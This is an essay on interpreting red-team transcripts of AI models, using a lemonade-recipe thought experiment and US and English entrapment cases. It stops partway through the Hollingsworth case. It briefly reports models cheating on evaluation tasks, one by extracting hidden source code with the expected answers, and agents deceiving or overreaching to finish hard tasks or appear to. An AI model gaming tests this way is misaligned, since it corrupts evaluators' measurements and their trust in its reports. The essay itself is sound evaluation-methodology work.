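# When a Red-Team Prompt Reveals a Model's Capability and When It Supplies It

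## What evaluators ask when a prompt produces dangerous output

Red-teaming an AI model means trying to make it produce harmful output in order to measure or reduce the risk. The US military used the term "red team" in the 1960s for exercises that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, and computer security and then AI companies adopted it. An AI red team may consist of subject experts, volunteers at a public event, or other language models that write the prompts. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six such exercises, including OpenAI's on GPT-4 and Anthropic's on Claude 2, and found no agreement on the purpose of red-teaming, how to do it or what to publish. Specific examples of the harmful behaviour were public in only half of the cases.

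When examples are published, they are usually transcripts of a prompt and the model's response. Transcripts need more interpretation than they seem to. Suppose a company treats its lemonade recipe as a dangerous secret, and two testers check whether a chatbot will reveal it. The first pastes in seven of the recipe's eight steps, including quantities, adds that the missing step uses "the stuff bees make", and asks for the full recipe as a numbered list. The chatbot returns all eight steps, with honey in the right place. The second tester types "How does the company make its lemonade?" and gets the same eight steps. Both can truthfully report that the chatbot produced the full recipe, but only the second learned much about what the chatbot knew, because the first had supplied almost all of the recipe in the prompt.

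### Can it, would it, and who answers for it

Capability is what a model can do when used in some realistic way, whether or not it does so by default. Propensity is how often a model does something in a given kind of situation when it could do otherwise. Responsibility concerns who has to answer for the output, whether that is the person who typed the prompt, the company that trained the model or the company that sold access to it.

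The short lemonade question is decent evidence of capability, because the tester didn't supply the recipe. It is weaker evidence of propensity, because one answer doesn't give a rate. The pasted recipe is poor evidence of capability, but it does show that the chatbot's safeguards (the refusals, filters or account controls meant to stop harmful use) let the request through. Another tester might get forty refusals and then, after telling a long story about a lemonade museum, get the recipe without supplying any of its steps. That chatbot can clearly produce the recipe, but it seems fairly unlikely to do so for an ordinary customer. Nobody can determine responsibility from any of these transcripts, because it depends on facts outside the conversation, such as what the developer promised, which law applies and what the tester did with the recipe afterwards.

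Estimates of a model's capability can vary widely depending on how evaluators score cheating. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated often, in one task by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. If METR counts the cheating runs as failures, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours. If it counts them as successes, the time horizon exceeds 270 hours, well outside the range that the tasks can measure reliably. Excluding those runs gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement of capability.

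The same runs are much more useful as evidence of propensity, and METR lists cheating among the model's overt undesirable propensities. But METR believes that the prompts around a task and the exact wording of its instructions can also change the cheating rate, so some of the cheating that looks like the model's habit may result from the tester's phrasing.

### What it takes to have a capability

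According to the philosophers Harding and Sharadin in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), most people who test models work with a simple idea of capability, on which a model can do something if it does it reliably under some set of conditions (a prompt, a sampling method, a set of tools). This idea has merit because models are sensitive to wording, so a failure under one prompt is only weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, just as a bilingual person who speaks only English at work hasn't lost her Portuguese.

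Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found latent capabilities, which a model already has but ordinary prompting doesn't show, in small image-generating models. They trained the models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training images. For part of the training, ordinary input failed to produce a small blue circle, but intervening on the model's internal representations produced one. These were toy models making pictures 32 pixels wide, and the researchers hypothesize that the result extends to generative models in general.

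The simple idea wrongly credits the model with answers that the tester wrote. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a chatbot to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The chatbot outputs 57, which is correct, but nobody would call this addition. Yet a tester could write the right number into every prompt in the same way, and the chatbot would then reliably produce correct sums under some set of conditions, which is all the simple idea requires.

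They fix this by adding a condition. A model can do something if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing that thing. As shorthand, they say the model succeeds when it "tries", without claiming that there is a mind behind the trying. Their test for trying is whether the output changes when a detail of the prompt that matters to the task changes, and stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. If the user swaps 23 for 24 and the chatbot still outputs 57, it was copying.

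This works rather well on the lemonade example. Suppose the tester with the seven steps changes six lemons to three before pasting them in. A chatbot whose output is directed at the company's actual recipe should correct the number to six, or at least point out the error, while one that is tidying up text will list three. The tester with the short question can rephrase it and check that the recipe stays the same, then ask about a rival's lemonade and check that the recipe changes.

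On this account, the tester discards every output that wasn't an attempt and measures how often the rest succeed. Refusals therefore don't count against capability, and neither does a filter outside the model. If the filter caught every harmful output, Harding and Sharadin would say that the model keeps its general ability but lacks the ability as deployed. A red team that reports what "the system" can do should say which of these two abilities it tested.

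Harding and Sharadin themselves raise a difficulty for the account. Suppose a developer trained a model so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, so under the account, it still has the ability. Most people would want to say that the training had removed it. Philosophers have known about this problem in the human case for decades, and the available fix is to require that the model have some action practically open to it that would typically lead to the result if tried. For a text model, Harding and Sharadin suggest reading "practically open" as a matter of probability: how likely the model is, given the prompt and the other conditions, to write something that counts as the action.

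That seems like the right direction, but it depends on something testers can't fully observe. An output that is extremely unlikely under every prompt anyone has tried may be quite likely under one nobody has thought of. A tester who never sees an attempt has learned mostly about her own prompts, and can't conclude that the model is incapable.

### Why evaluators push hard

Evaluators use elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to get the best performance a model can give, because a half-hearted prompt understates what a determined person could get. METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines give three reasons for the effort. First, someone who steals a model, or downloads an open one, can fine-tune it, that is, train it further on a comparatively small set of examples. Second, even where nobody can fine-tune it, a widely used model will have many users trying many approaches,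 and it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting might achieve. Third, an outside evaluator may worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test.

METR's guidelines focus on how an evaluator should handle failures. METR calls a failure spurious if a bug fix or a little training would remove it. Examples include ethical refusals, truncated instructions and broken tools. The evaluator should fix a spurious failure and rerun the task, patch over it and continue the run, or count the run as a success. Muddled reasoning about a tricky technical concept is a real failure. The evaluator may try to train or prompt it away on practice tasks, but must count it if it occurs in the final test. METR also describes some failures as tradeoffs, where an easy fix for one kind of task may cause problems on another, and gives the evaluator some discretion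 over these.

Counting a refusal as a success requires a strong assumption about what the model can do. A chatbot that refuses to give a lemonade recipe may not know one, so an evaluator who scores the refusal as a success is crediting the model with an answer nobody has seen. METR acknowledges that its method can overestimate capability if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious. If the evaluator has the necessary access, training the model not to refuse and then rerunning the task seems much safer.

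METR's treatment of hints is more useful for the lemonade case. It counts a failure as spurious if the model lacked general information, such as the current date or how its tools work, because an evaluator could put that information into every prompt. It counts the failure as real if the model lacked a hint specific to the one task. This distinction separates eliciting an answer from supplying it fairly well. Telling a model to check its work before submitting it is elicitation, while the hint "the stuff bees make" supplies part of the recipe. The distinction is less clear for advice that would help across a whole field, such as a laboratory trick that every trained chemist knows. The evaluator then has to decide whether the people she is worried about would know it too.

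METR describes these rules as informed guesses and had not run a full evaluation using them when it published them in March 2024. Its resources page labels the collection version 0.1 and a "beta". Even intensive elicitation can underestimate a model's capability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that fine-tuning a model to imitate human demonstrations might miss what it can do, since it may perform better with strategies that no human would use.

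Elicitation makes a transcript mostly useless as evidence of a model's propensity, whatever it does for evidence of capability. An evaluator who has trained a model not to refuse can't then report how often the model refuses. When people want to know how often a model tries to do the harmful thing, Harding and Sharadin recommend measuring that separately. Artificial test scenarios raise a similar worry. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR put little weight on propensity benchmarks or synthetic demonstrations of misalignment when it studied agents inside four AI companies. It relied more on incidents that companies had reported and on cheating in its own hard tasks, among other evidence. METR found that agents routinely deceived or overreached to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of an agent taking egregious action to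 gain long-term power.

### The questioner who did not know the answer

The simplest way to find out who supplied a result is to vary whether the questioner knows the answer, as the psychologist Oskar Pfungst did in 1907 with a horse called Clever Hans. Hans performed in Germany in the early twentieth century, tapping out the answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. He could do it for strangers as well as for his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, which seemed to rule out a secret signal between them. Pfungst found that Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew the answer and nearly always wrong when the questioner didn't. Hans also did badly when blinkers kept him from seeing the questioner. He was watching for small changes in the questioner's posture and expression as his taps reached the right number, and von Osten didn't know he was making them.

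Hans did have a remarkable capability, which was reading people. It just wasn't the one on the poster.

An AI tester can copy Pfungst's control by having someone who has never seen the lemonade recipe write the prompts and someone who has seen it grade the answers. This separation matters most in specialised fields, where the person who can recognise a right answer is often the one writing the prompts. An expert who replies "are you sure about step four?" whenever step four is wrong is cueing the model, as von Osten's face cued his horse. The control only prevents the questioner from supplying the recipe's content. Someone who knows nothing about lemonade can still choose a harmful goal for the model and keep pressing for an hour.

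Courts have long dealt with claims that a defendant was nagged into a crime. The entrapment defence applies when government agents induced a crime that the defendant was not predisposed to commit, meaning that he was not ready to commit it before and apart from their influence. Inducement means pressure, persuasion or reward that goes beyond offering an opportunity.

Applied by analogy to a tester and a model, the defence suggests four questions:

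1. Who originated the aim?
2. How much pressure did the tester apply?
3. What content or means did the tester supply?
4. What would have happened without the tester?

The courtroom analogy is imperfect. Pressure from an agent weakens the case against a defendant, but pressure from a tester doesn't weaken a finding of capability as long as the tester supplies no part of the answer. It does weaken a finding of propensity, so the analogy is much closer there. The last question is also harder to apply to a chatbot. A defendant had a life before the agents arrived, but a chatbot writes nothing until somebody prompts it, so "without the tester" has to mean with some other user. The evaluator has to specify which user, such as a curious customer or a patient thief with a search engine. Research on uplift covers the comparison with what people can do using other resources. Unlike a court, a tester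 can repeat the test, running the same model a thousand times with the hint about bees and a thousand times without it.

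## Jacobson v. United States and the test of prior disposition

In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether government agents had found a willing criminal in Keith Jacobson or turned him into one. Jacobson was a veteran in his fifties who farmed in Nebraska and supported his elderly father.

In February 1984 Jacobson ordered two magazines from an adult bookstore in California. The magazines contained photographs of minors, which he testified he hadn't expected. Receiving them was legal at the time under both federal and Nebraska law. Within three months Congress had made it a crime to receive child sexual abuse material through the mail. In the month the new law passed, postal inspectors found Jacobson's name on the bookstore's mailing list.

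### Twenty-six months of mail

In January 1985 a postal inspector wrote to Jacobson in the name of the American Hedonist Society, which didn't exist. The letter asserted a right to read whatever one likes and offered membership. Jacobson joined and filled in a questionnaire about his tastes. His answers showed some interest in the illegal subject, but he also said he opposed pedophilia.

The Postal Service then left him alone until May 1986, when a new employee came across his name in a file. He next heard from two invented organizations, first a research company and then the Heartland Institute for a New Tomorrow, which claimed to lobby against laws restricting sexual freedom and said that catalogue sales would pay for the lobbying. Jacobson wrote back that freedom of the press was under attack. The institute sent him a list of possible pen pals, but he contacted none of them. An inspector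 then wrote to him as "Carl Long", using a tactic called mirroring, or reflecting whatever interests the other person expresses. Jacobson wrote Long two letters, neither of which mentioned illegal material, and then stopped.

By March 1987 the government still had no evidence that Jacobson had ever intentionally possessed such material. Nobody had checked whether he was getting suspicious mail from anyone other than the government. The Customs Service took his name from the Postal Service's lists for a sting of its own and sent him a brochure from a made-up Canadian company. He placed an order, which nobody filled. The Postal Service also wrote to him again, posing as a trading company in the Far East. In the letter it dismissed public concern as "hysterical nonsense", complained of international censorship and asked him to affirm that he wasn't an undercover agent. Jacobson replied, received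 a catalogue and ordered a magazine. Agents delivered a photocopy of it and arrested him. In his house they found the two magazines from 1984 and the government's mailings, but nothing else to suggest that he collected such material. He explained at trial that he had wanted to see what all the trouble was about.

A jury convicted Jacobson, and a divided appeals court upheld the conviction. The Supreme Court reversed it five to four. By then, he had completed his sentence of community service (Colquitt, 2004, *Rethinking Entrapment*).

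### What the prosecution had to prove

The federal entrapment defence requires both inducement and a lack of predisposition. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Entrapment*, an archived page of guidance for prosecutors, says that asking someone to commit a crime or lying to him isn't enough to show inducement. The agents must have used at least persuasion or mild coercion, appealed to need, sympathy or friendship, or promised something extraordinary. The page describes predisposition as by far the more important element, because a predisposed defendant loses however strong the inducement was.

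The government didn't dispute that it had induced Jacobson to commit the crime. The remaining issue was predisposition, so the prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was disposed to commit it before agents first approached him.

Prosecutors can usually prove predisposition easily. When an undercover agent offers to sell drugs and the target promptly buys them, his promptness serves as proof that he was already disposed to buy. Justice Byron White, who wrote for the majority, accepted this reasoning. He thought that if agents had simply offered Jacobson the illegal material and he had promptly ordered it, the trial judge would probably not have needed to instruct the jury on entrapment.

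But when Jacobson ordered promptly, he had already been receiving letters for 26 months. The majority agreed that he had become predisposed by May 1987, but the prosecution had to show that the letters hadn't made him so. His order couldn't show this, because a man who was always willing and a man whom agents had persuaded would both have sent it. The Court needed evidence free of the agents' influence, much as Pfungst needed a questioner who didn't know the answer.

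The government had little evidence from before the mailings that Jacobson was predisposed to commit the crime, only his 1984 order, which was legal at the time. White reasoned that most people obey laws they disapprove of, whether from respect or fear, so a person who did something while it was lawful may well stop when it becomes a crime. The order showed at most what White called a "generic inclination", and much of what a person with that inclination might do was legal. Jacobson's replies to the questionnaires and letters showed his tastes and his politics, but hardly that he would commit this crime. And the mailings had repeatedly suggested that he ought to be allowed to have the material, and that getting it was part of a fight against censorship. White concluded that no rational jury could find, beyond reasonable doubt, a predisposition independent of the mailings.

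### O'Connor's dissent

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor thought a rational jury could easily find that Jacobson was predisposed. Agents gave him two opportunities to buy illegal material, and he took both, writing each time that he expected to order more. Nobody threatened him, begged him or played on a friendship. No agent met him in person, and the supposed pressure came from letters he could have thrown away.

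She also gave little weight to the political pressure. One invented group had said that catalogue sales would pay for lobbying, but the catalogues Jacobson received came almost a year later, from different invented companies, and didn't mention any political use of the money. She thought the questionnaires were a sensible way for inspectors to check who was interested first, because sending illegal catalogues to strangers would shock some of them and might reach children.

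O'Connor's main legal objection was about when courts should assess predisposition. She read the earlier cases as setting that moment at an agent's first suggestion of the crime, but the majority had moved it back to the first contact of any kind. She predicted that every defendant would now blame his predisposition on something an agent did before suggesting the crime. A man who took a bribe would say that the description of the money had implanted the desire for it, and a drug buyer would say the same about the description of the drug's purity. Stings have to advertise such things because real criminals do. The majority said that ordinary stings would be safe, but O'Connor found no principle in its opinion that protected them. She also feared that courts and investigators would read the ruling as requiring evidence against a person before agents could even write to him.

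In a part of the dissent that Justice Antonin Scalia didn't join, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accused the majority of redefining predisposition. A person could commit this crime without knowing it was illegal, as long as he knew what he was receiving. Yet the majority discounted Jacobson's 1984 order because it was lawful at the time, which she took to mean that prosecutors had to show he was ready to break the law knowingly. They would then have to prove more to defeat an entrapment defence than to prove the offence itself. White denied in a footnote that the Court had required proof of a knowing violation.

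The disagreement about timing more or less decides the case. Jacobson's quick order is good evidence against him if his disposition only had to exist before the first illegal catalogue in spring 1987, but it is nearly worthless if the disposition had to exist before January 1985. The majority seems right to use the earlier date. The trial judge had told the jurors to consider Jacobson's disposition "before contact with law-enforcement officers", and O'Connor called the jury's instructions accurate. The government had also conceded the point at oral argument. But O'Connor was right that the majority drew no clear line between an advertisement and a campaign. It found twenty-six months too long but did not say whether six would have been.

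Her fear for ordinary stings looks exaggerated in hindsight. *Recent Entrapment Cases*, another page of the U.S. Department of Justice's archived guidance, describes Jacobson's facts as unusual, since most stings involve fewer contacts over a shorter time. Prosecutors have an interest in reading the case that way, but the defence does seem to succeed rarely. Colquitt found 138 appellate opinions from 2002 that involved an entrapment defence, and the defence succeeded in seven of them. He cautions that such a count misses plea bargains, acquittals and cases in which nobody brought charges.

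### Sorrells, Sherman and the objective test

The rule that divided the Court in 1992 dates from *Sorrells v. United States* (1932), in which the Supreme Court first recognised entrapment as a defence. During Prohibition, an undercover agent visited Sorrells at home and reminisced with him about his service in the First World War. The agent asked for whiskey as many as five times. Sorrells said that he didn't "fool with whiskey", but eventually went and got half a gallon. The majority held that Congress couldn't have meant its liquor law to punish otherwise innocent people whom officials had lured into breaking it. It sent the case back so that a jury could decide whether Sorrells was such a person. The prosecution had evidence that he had a reputation as a rum runner.

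In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), a government informer met Sherman at a doctor's office where both men were being treated for addiction. The informer claimed that his treatment wasn't working and asked Sherman to get him drugs. Sherman was reluctant, but the informer kept asking, and Sherman finally supplied him at no profit. Sherman had drug offences on his record, but the U.S. Supreme Court thought they were too old to show that he was ready to sell. It found entrapment as a matter of law, without leaving the question to a jury. O'Connor relied on this case in her *Jacobson* dissent because the informer's failed attempts showed that Sherman had been unwilling.

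In 1932, Justice Owen Roberts objected to his colleagues' focus on the defendant. He thought courts should refuse to try a crime that the government's own agents had instigated, whatever the defendant's reputation. Justice Felix Frankfurter took the same position in Sherman's case, as did Justice Potter Stewart in 1973. Under their approach, called the objective test, the judge asks how the police conduct would affect a law-abiding person and ignores the defendant's character. Under the majority's subjective test, the jury asks whether the defendant was predisposed to commit the crime. Federal courts and most states use the subjective test. California's Supreme Court adopted the objective test in *People v. Barraza* (1979), asking whether the agent's conduct was "likely to induce a normally law-abiding person to commit the offense".

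The objective test has advantages. Jurors don't hear that the defendant is said to be a rum runner, and the police are judged on something they control. But there is no agreed standard for how much temptation a law-abiding person can resist. Colquitt recounts two decoy cases. In Tampa, an officer posed as a drunk, leaning against a wall with $150 sticking out of his back pocket. A passer-by named Cruz walked on, came back ten or fifteen minutes later and took the money. Florida's Supreme Court found in 1985 that the operation went too far. Nobody had been robbing drunks in that area, and the police had used enough cash to make the theft a felony and displayed it too enticingly. Two years later, a New Jersey court upheld a conviction after a decoy sat near the Atlantic City Boardwalk with dollar bills in his shirt pocket. It would be a "sad commentary on our society", the judges wrote, if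 a vulnerable person's mere presence could induce an ordinary person to commit a crime. The New Jersey robbers had armed themselves with a rock, which probably weighed against them, but the two courts also seem to have disagreed about how much temptation an ordinary person can resist.

### Looseley and the unexceptional opportunity

English law doesn't treat entrapment as a defence, because the defendant still committed the crime intentionally. A judge can instead halt the prosecution as an abuse of the court's process. In *R v Looseley* (2001), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, explained when a judge should do so. Lord Nicholls began with easy cases. Plain-clothes officers buy cans of lager from a shopkeeper whose licence doesn't allow him to sell them singly, or hail a taxi outside the area where its driver may work. The officers behave as any customer might, and nobody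 objects. At the other extreme, which Nicholls called "state-created crime", an officer badgers a vulnerable addict to supply drugs, offering more and more money until he gives in.

For the cases in between, his guide was whether the police had merely given the defendant an "unexceptional opportunity" to break the law. The Law Gazette's *Entrapment by undercover police officers* reports that the Lords also required the police to have done no more than others might be expected to do in the circumstances.

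*Sang is Dead, Loosely Speaking* (Bronitt, 2002) summarises the two cases before the Lords. In the first, an undercover officer posing as a buyer approached Looseley, a suspected dealer, and bought heroin from him three times. In the second, officers sold a man cheap contraband cigarettes and then asked him to find them heroin. He was reluctant, so they supplied more cheap cigarettes and kept talking to him until he found some. The trial judge halted that prosecution. Looseley lost his appeal, but the Lords decided the second case in the defendant's favour.

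The Lords rejected the American focus on predisposition. Lord Nicholls thought a defendant's readiness to offend doesn't excuse the police for misusing their power, and Lord Hoffmann worried that anyone with a criminal record would otherwise be "fair game" for the rest of his life. The Lords also disapproved of "virtue-testing", Nicholls's term for offering people temptations at random, without good reason, to see who gives in. But Hoffmann and Lord Hutton both allowed officers some persistence, because drug dealers are wary of strangers. Hutton asked whether the defendant would have behaved the same way if somebody else had offered him a similar opportunity.

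Looseley was still binding when the Court of Appeal considered *Ali Syed, R. v* (2018), the case of a young man who had planned a terrorist attack in online chats with an undercover officer. The prosecution produced a log of 876 entries, in which Syed asked for weapons, pressed the officer when nothing arrived, and suggested a bomb as an alternative. He looked for targets on his own. The defence described him as a vulnerable person playing a game. The trial judge found that Syed had been "in the driving seat", and the Court of Appeal saw no suggestion in the evidence that the attack was the officer's idea. The defence also complained that nobody could see what had happened before the first logged message. The trial judge replied that if someone had lured Syed earlier, Syed could have given evidence about it.

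### Does predisposition exist?

Allen, Luttrell and Kreeger (1999) think predisposition, which American courts have argued over for decades, is imaginary. They assume that nearly everyone has a price. A person who turns down a bribe would probably accept a much larger one, and only a few people would refuse any amount. If so, everyone but those few is predisposed to crime, and the term can't distinguish one defendant from another. A guilty act shows only that someone offered the defendant enough.

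They also argue that the subjective and objective tests almost never give different results. Jurors can't observe a defendant's state of mind, so when they have to decide whether he was predisposed, they mostly imagine how a reasonable person would have reacted to the same offer. A judge does the same under the objective test.

Allen and colleagues propose that courts ask whether the inducement exceeded the market level, meaning what a real criminal would have offered. They count emotional inducements, such as sympathy and friendship, as well as money. The argument for the test rests on the purposes of punishment, which are to deter crimes, lock up those who would commit them and reform offenders. If a man breaks the law only for an inducement that no real criminal would offer, convicting him does very little for any of these purposes, because he wasn't otherwise going to commit the crime.

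Allen and colleagues borrow an example from Judge Richard Posner, in which the police offer a derelict $100,000 to commit a minor crime. Suppose the crime usually pays $200. If the man would accept $200, he would presumably have accepted it from a real criminal, and a court should convict him. If he accepts only at $100,000, it should acquit. Now suppose an agent offers $200, the man refuses nine times, and the agent keeps coming back until he agrees. The price is the market rate, but a real criminal would have found someone else long before the tenth request. Allen and colleagues treat that persistence as part of the inducement, so the court should acquit him. They explain Sherman's case in the same way, and their test fits the case well.

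The test proposed by Allen and colleagues does less well on Jacobson's case. They conclude that agents entrapped him, because no rational seller would spend years cultivating one customer before offering him anything. But they admit that they don't know this market and are assuming it resembles others. O'Connor thought the mailings resembled real sellers' advertising, so she would presumably have disagreed. Allen and colleagues want the police to bring expert evidence about prices and practices, which would help. Without it, jurors would have to guess how an illegal market works instead of guessing what the defendant was thinking.

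Louis Michael Seidman, a law professor, argues that blame depends on why a person is likely to commit a crime, not on how rare the offer is. A man who would hurt a stranger for $100,000 doesn't become a better man because few people can pay that much. Allen and colleagues answer that nobody in a staged crime suffers the harm the law is meant to prevent, and note that courts don't allow the entrapment defence when someone does get hurt.

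A defender of the subjective test can reply more simply that the price at which someone will commit a crime is itself a disposition. Someone who agrees at $200 differs from someone who holds out for $100,000, and it is reasonable to call the first "predisposed." Posner, in the opinion that supplied the example, described predisposition as "inordinate willingness" to take part in crime. The argument from prices works only against a trait that people either have or lack, so it doesn't apply to an AI model's propensity, which is a rate and therefore comes in degrees.

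The English judges would object to the market test for a different reason, which is that it lets police test people's virtue at random. Police would pass it even if they offered drugs at street prices to everyone leaving a railway station. Colquitt declines to choose between the subjective and objective tests. He argues that whichever test is used, the defence comes too late to spare anyone the arrest, the trial and the disgrace, and that the police may achieve what they wanted without a conviction.

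### The tests applied to a prompt

An evaluator who wants to measure a model's propensity, rather than its capability, can use each of the judges' tests.

Under the subjective test, the evaluator would ask whether the model would do this for an ordinary request. The Supreme Court could only infer from two old magazines how Jacobson would have responded to an illegal catalogue in January 1985, but the evaluator can test the model directly. She takes the last message of a forty-message conversation, adds whatever facts it needs to make sense, and sends it to the model many times, each time in a new conversation. If the model complies about as often as before, the first thirty-nine messages made little difference. If it nearly always refuses, those messages were largely responsible for its compliance, and she should report the result as a finding about long conversations. O'Connor's objection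 still has some force here, because real users have long conversations too.

For the objective test, she needs a stand-in for the law-abiding person. She could give the full prompt to several models that reliably refuse the plain request. If they all comply, the prompt is probably very coercive, and she learns little about the original model. If only the original model complies, she learns something about it. She still has to choose which models count as law-abiding, and that may be as hard for her to settle as it was for the Florida and New Jersey courts.

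Looseley suggests asking whether a user might ordinarily make the request. Syed's case also suggests that a published transcript should start at the first message, because a reader who sees only the end can't tell who led the conversation, and the model can't provide evidence of what came before.

The market test raises the question of whether real users would apply the same pressure as the tester. Experiments that vary the pressure in a prompt can show how much it changes a model's behaviour, but not how common such pressure is. To learn that, an evaluator needs records of ordinary use that show how often people persist after a refusal, invent an emergency or claim to be in charge. Without those records, she is in the same position as Allen and colleagues were with Jacobson's market.

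Allen and colleagues don't count a very high offer from the police as entrapment if such offers sometimes occur in the real world. This exception matters a great deal for chatbots. If a chatbot has 100 million users and one in a million would keep going through forty refusals, that is a hundred people. If a single success could do serious damage, the evaluator has good reason to be as persistent as they are. But if she wants to describe how the chatbot treats its customers, she should mention the forty refusals.

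## Russell, Hollingsworth and agents who supply the means

The main issue in Jacobson's case was how long government agents had spent trying to persuade him. In other entrapment cases, the agents used little persuasion but gave the defendant something he needed for the crime, such as a chemical, a supply of drugs or a paying customer. American judges have disagreed about whether such help matters, and much of the disagreement is about whether the defendant could have got it elsewhere.

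### The chemical on Whidbey Island

In December 1969 Joe Shapiro, an undercover narcotics agent looking for a methamphetamine laboratory, met Richard Russell and John and Patrick Connolly at Russell's home on Whidbey Island, in Washington State. Shapiro claimed to represent an organization that wanted to control the regional trade, and offered the men an essential ingredient in return for half of the methamphetamine they made with it. Patrick Connolly said he had made three pounds since May. At the laboratory, Shapiro saw an empty bottle labelled with the ingredient's name.

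Two days later Shapiro brought 100 grams of the chemical and watched the men use it. He took his half of the drug and bought part of the rest for $60. When he came back a month later, Connolly said he was still interested in the arrangement but had recently obtained two more bottles of the chemical and needed a couple of days to finish them. Shapiro returned with a search warrant.

A jury convicted Russell, but an appeals court reversed the conviction because Shapiro had supplied a scarce and essential chemical ingredient. The court considered this "an intolerable degree of governmental participation in the criminal enterprise". The chemical was scarce partly because Shapiro's bureau had asked suppliers to stop selling it.

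The Supreme Court restored the conviction, five to four. In *United States v. Russell*, Justice William Rehnquist (1973) wrote that Russell had no entrapment defence because he had conceded that the jury could find him predisposed. Russell had also asked for a new constitutional rule barring prosecution when an agent supplied an indispensable means that the defendant couldn't have obtained otherwise, legally or illegally. Rehnquist pointed out that Russell would lose even under this rule, since the group had made the drug before Shapiro arrived and had more of the chemical after he left. He also thought that agents who infiltrate a drug ring need to offer something of value to gain the members' trust.

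Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, called it "quite irrelevant" that the men might have found the chemical elsewhere. In his view, supplying it made the government a participant in the crime. Justice Potter Stewart, who favoured the objective test, asked why Shapiro hadn't waited until the men found some and then bought the drug from them. Stewart took the offer as a sign that the chemical was hard to get. But an agent trying to win the group's trust would have made the same offer, so it is weak evidence either way. The other bottles are much better evidence, although Stewart noted that an accomplice, not Russell, had obtained them.

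Stewart added that if the chemical had been unobtainable from anyone else, supplying it would have been entrapment "under any definition". That isn't obvious under the subjective test, because the chemical's rarity doesn't change whether the defendant was willing to commit the crime. The majority didn't have to decide the point.

### Selling the government its own heroin

In February 1974 Charles Hampton sold heroin to undercover agents on two consecutive days. He knew Hutton, an informant for the Drug Enforcement Administration, from playing pool at a bar in St. Louis. According to the government's witnesses, Hampton had told Hutton that he needed money and knew where to get heroin. Hampton testified that Hutton had supplied all of it and had told him it was a harmless imitation, made by a pharmacist, that they could sell to gullible buyers.

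The jury must have rejected Hampton's claim that he thought the heroin was fake, because the judge had told jurors to convict only if Hampton knowingly broke the law. But they never had to decide who supplied the heroin. Hampton had asked the judge to tell them to acquit if the informant supplied it, even if Hampton was predisposed to commit the crime, and the judge refused. The Supreme Court therefore had to consider whether the conviction should stand even if the informant was the supplier.

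Hampton lost, five to three. In *Hampton v. United States*, Justice William Rehnquist (1976) acknowledged that the government had played a larger role than in Russell's case, because the drug it supplied was illegal and was what Hampton sold, but he considered this a difference of degree. He reasoned that Hampton could not use the entrapment defense because his lawyer had conceded predisposition. If the police had broken the law alongside a willing defendant, Rehnquist wrote, the remedy was to prosecute the police as well.

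Justice William Brennan's dissent described the government as "buying contraband from itself through an intermediary and jailing the intermediary". Russell's business existed before the agent came and continued after he left, whereas Hampton's alleged crimes began and ended with the government's involvement. Brennan thought police who suspect a man of dealing should just try to buy from him, because a dealer worth catching has his own supply.

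In a footnote, Brennan suggested a compromise. If a defendant produced evidence that the government had supplied the drugs, prosecutors would have to prove either that it hadn't or that the defendant would have obtained them elsewhere. This seems like a better rule than ignoring the source. Hampton might still have been convicted under it, because the jury could have believed the witnesses who said he knew where to get heroin.

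### Outrageous government conduct

In Russell's case, Rehnquist wrote that the Court might someday face police conduct "so outrageous that due process principles would absolutely bar" a conviction. Lawyers call the resulting defence "outrageous government conduct". A defendant can raise it even if he was predisposed to commit the crime, and a judge decides it instead of a jury. It rests on the Constitution's guarantee of due process, while the federal entrapment defence rests on an assumption about what Congress intended to punish.

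Three years later Rehnquist tried to rule out this defence for predisposed defendants, but only two justices joined his opinion. Justice Lewis Powell, joined by one colleague, voted to uphold Hampton's conviction but did not agree that predisposition always defeats the defence. The three dissenters also rejected that rule, so a majority of five left the defence available. Powell compared a professional drug dealer with a high-school student who sells to a few classmates. Both are predisposed, but he didn't want a rule that ignored the difference between them no matter how badly the police behaved. He also quoted another judge's view that agents must not instigate robberies and beatings just to gather evidence against a gang.

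Powell expected the defence to succeed rarely, especially in drug cases. An appeals court had reversed convictions on similar grounds in 1971. In that case, an agent had treated suspected makers of illegal liquor as partners, offered them a still, a site and an operator, and supplied them with sugar.

### The orthodontist's bank

William Pickard was an orthodontist in Arkansas whose other businesses kept failing. He had tried movie theatres, an amusement park, an apartment building and cookbooks written by his wife. In 1988 he and Arnold Hollingsworth, a farmer and businessman, decided to become international financiers. They raised $400,000, mostly from Pickard and his family, and obtained two foreign banking licences, but attracted no customers. In May 1990 Pickard advertised the licence from Grenada for sale in *USA Today* for $29,950.

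Thomas Rothrock, a customs agent, saw the advertisement on the day he attended a seminar on money laundering. He was the only person who responded. He telephoned under a false name and said he had cash to deposit offshore. Pickard mentioned that banks didn't have to report cash deposits under $10,000, so a larger sum could be split into several smaller deposits. They talked on and off until August and then not at all for more than five months, while Rothrock waited for money to use in the sting.

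In February 1991 Rothrock called again. When they met, he told Pickard that the cash came from smuggling guns to South Africa. Over the following months, Pickard and Hollingsworth took $200,000 from him in cash and wired the same amount to his bank account, for a fee of about ten percent. By the time agents arrested them in September, during another deal for $235,000, Hollingsworth had made $405.

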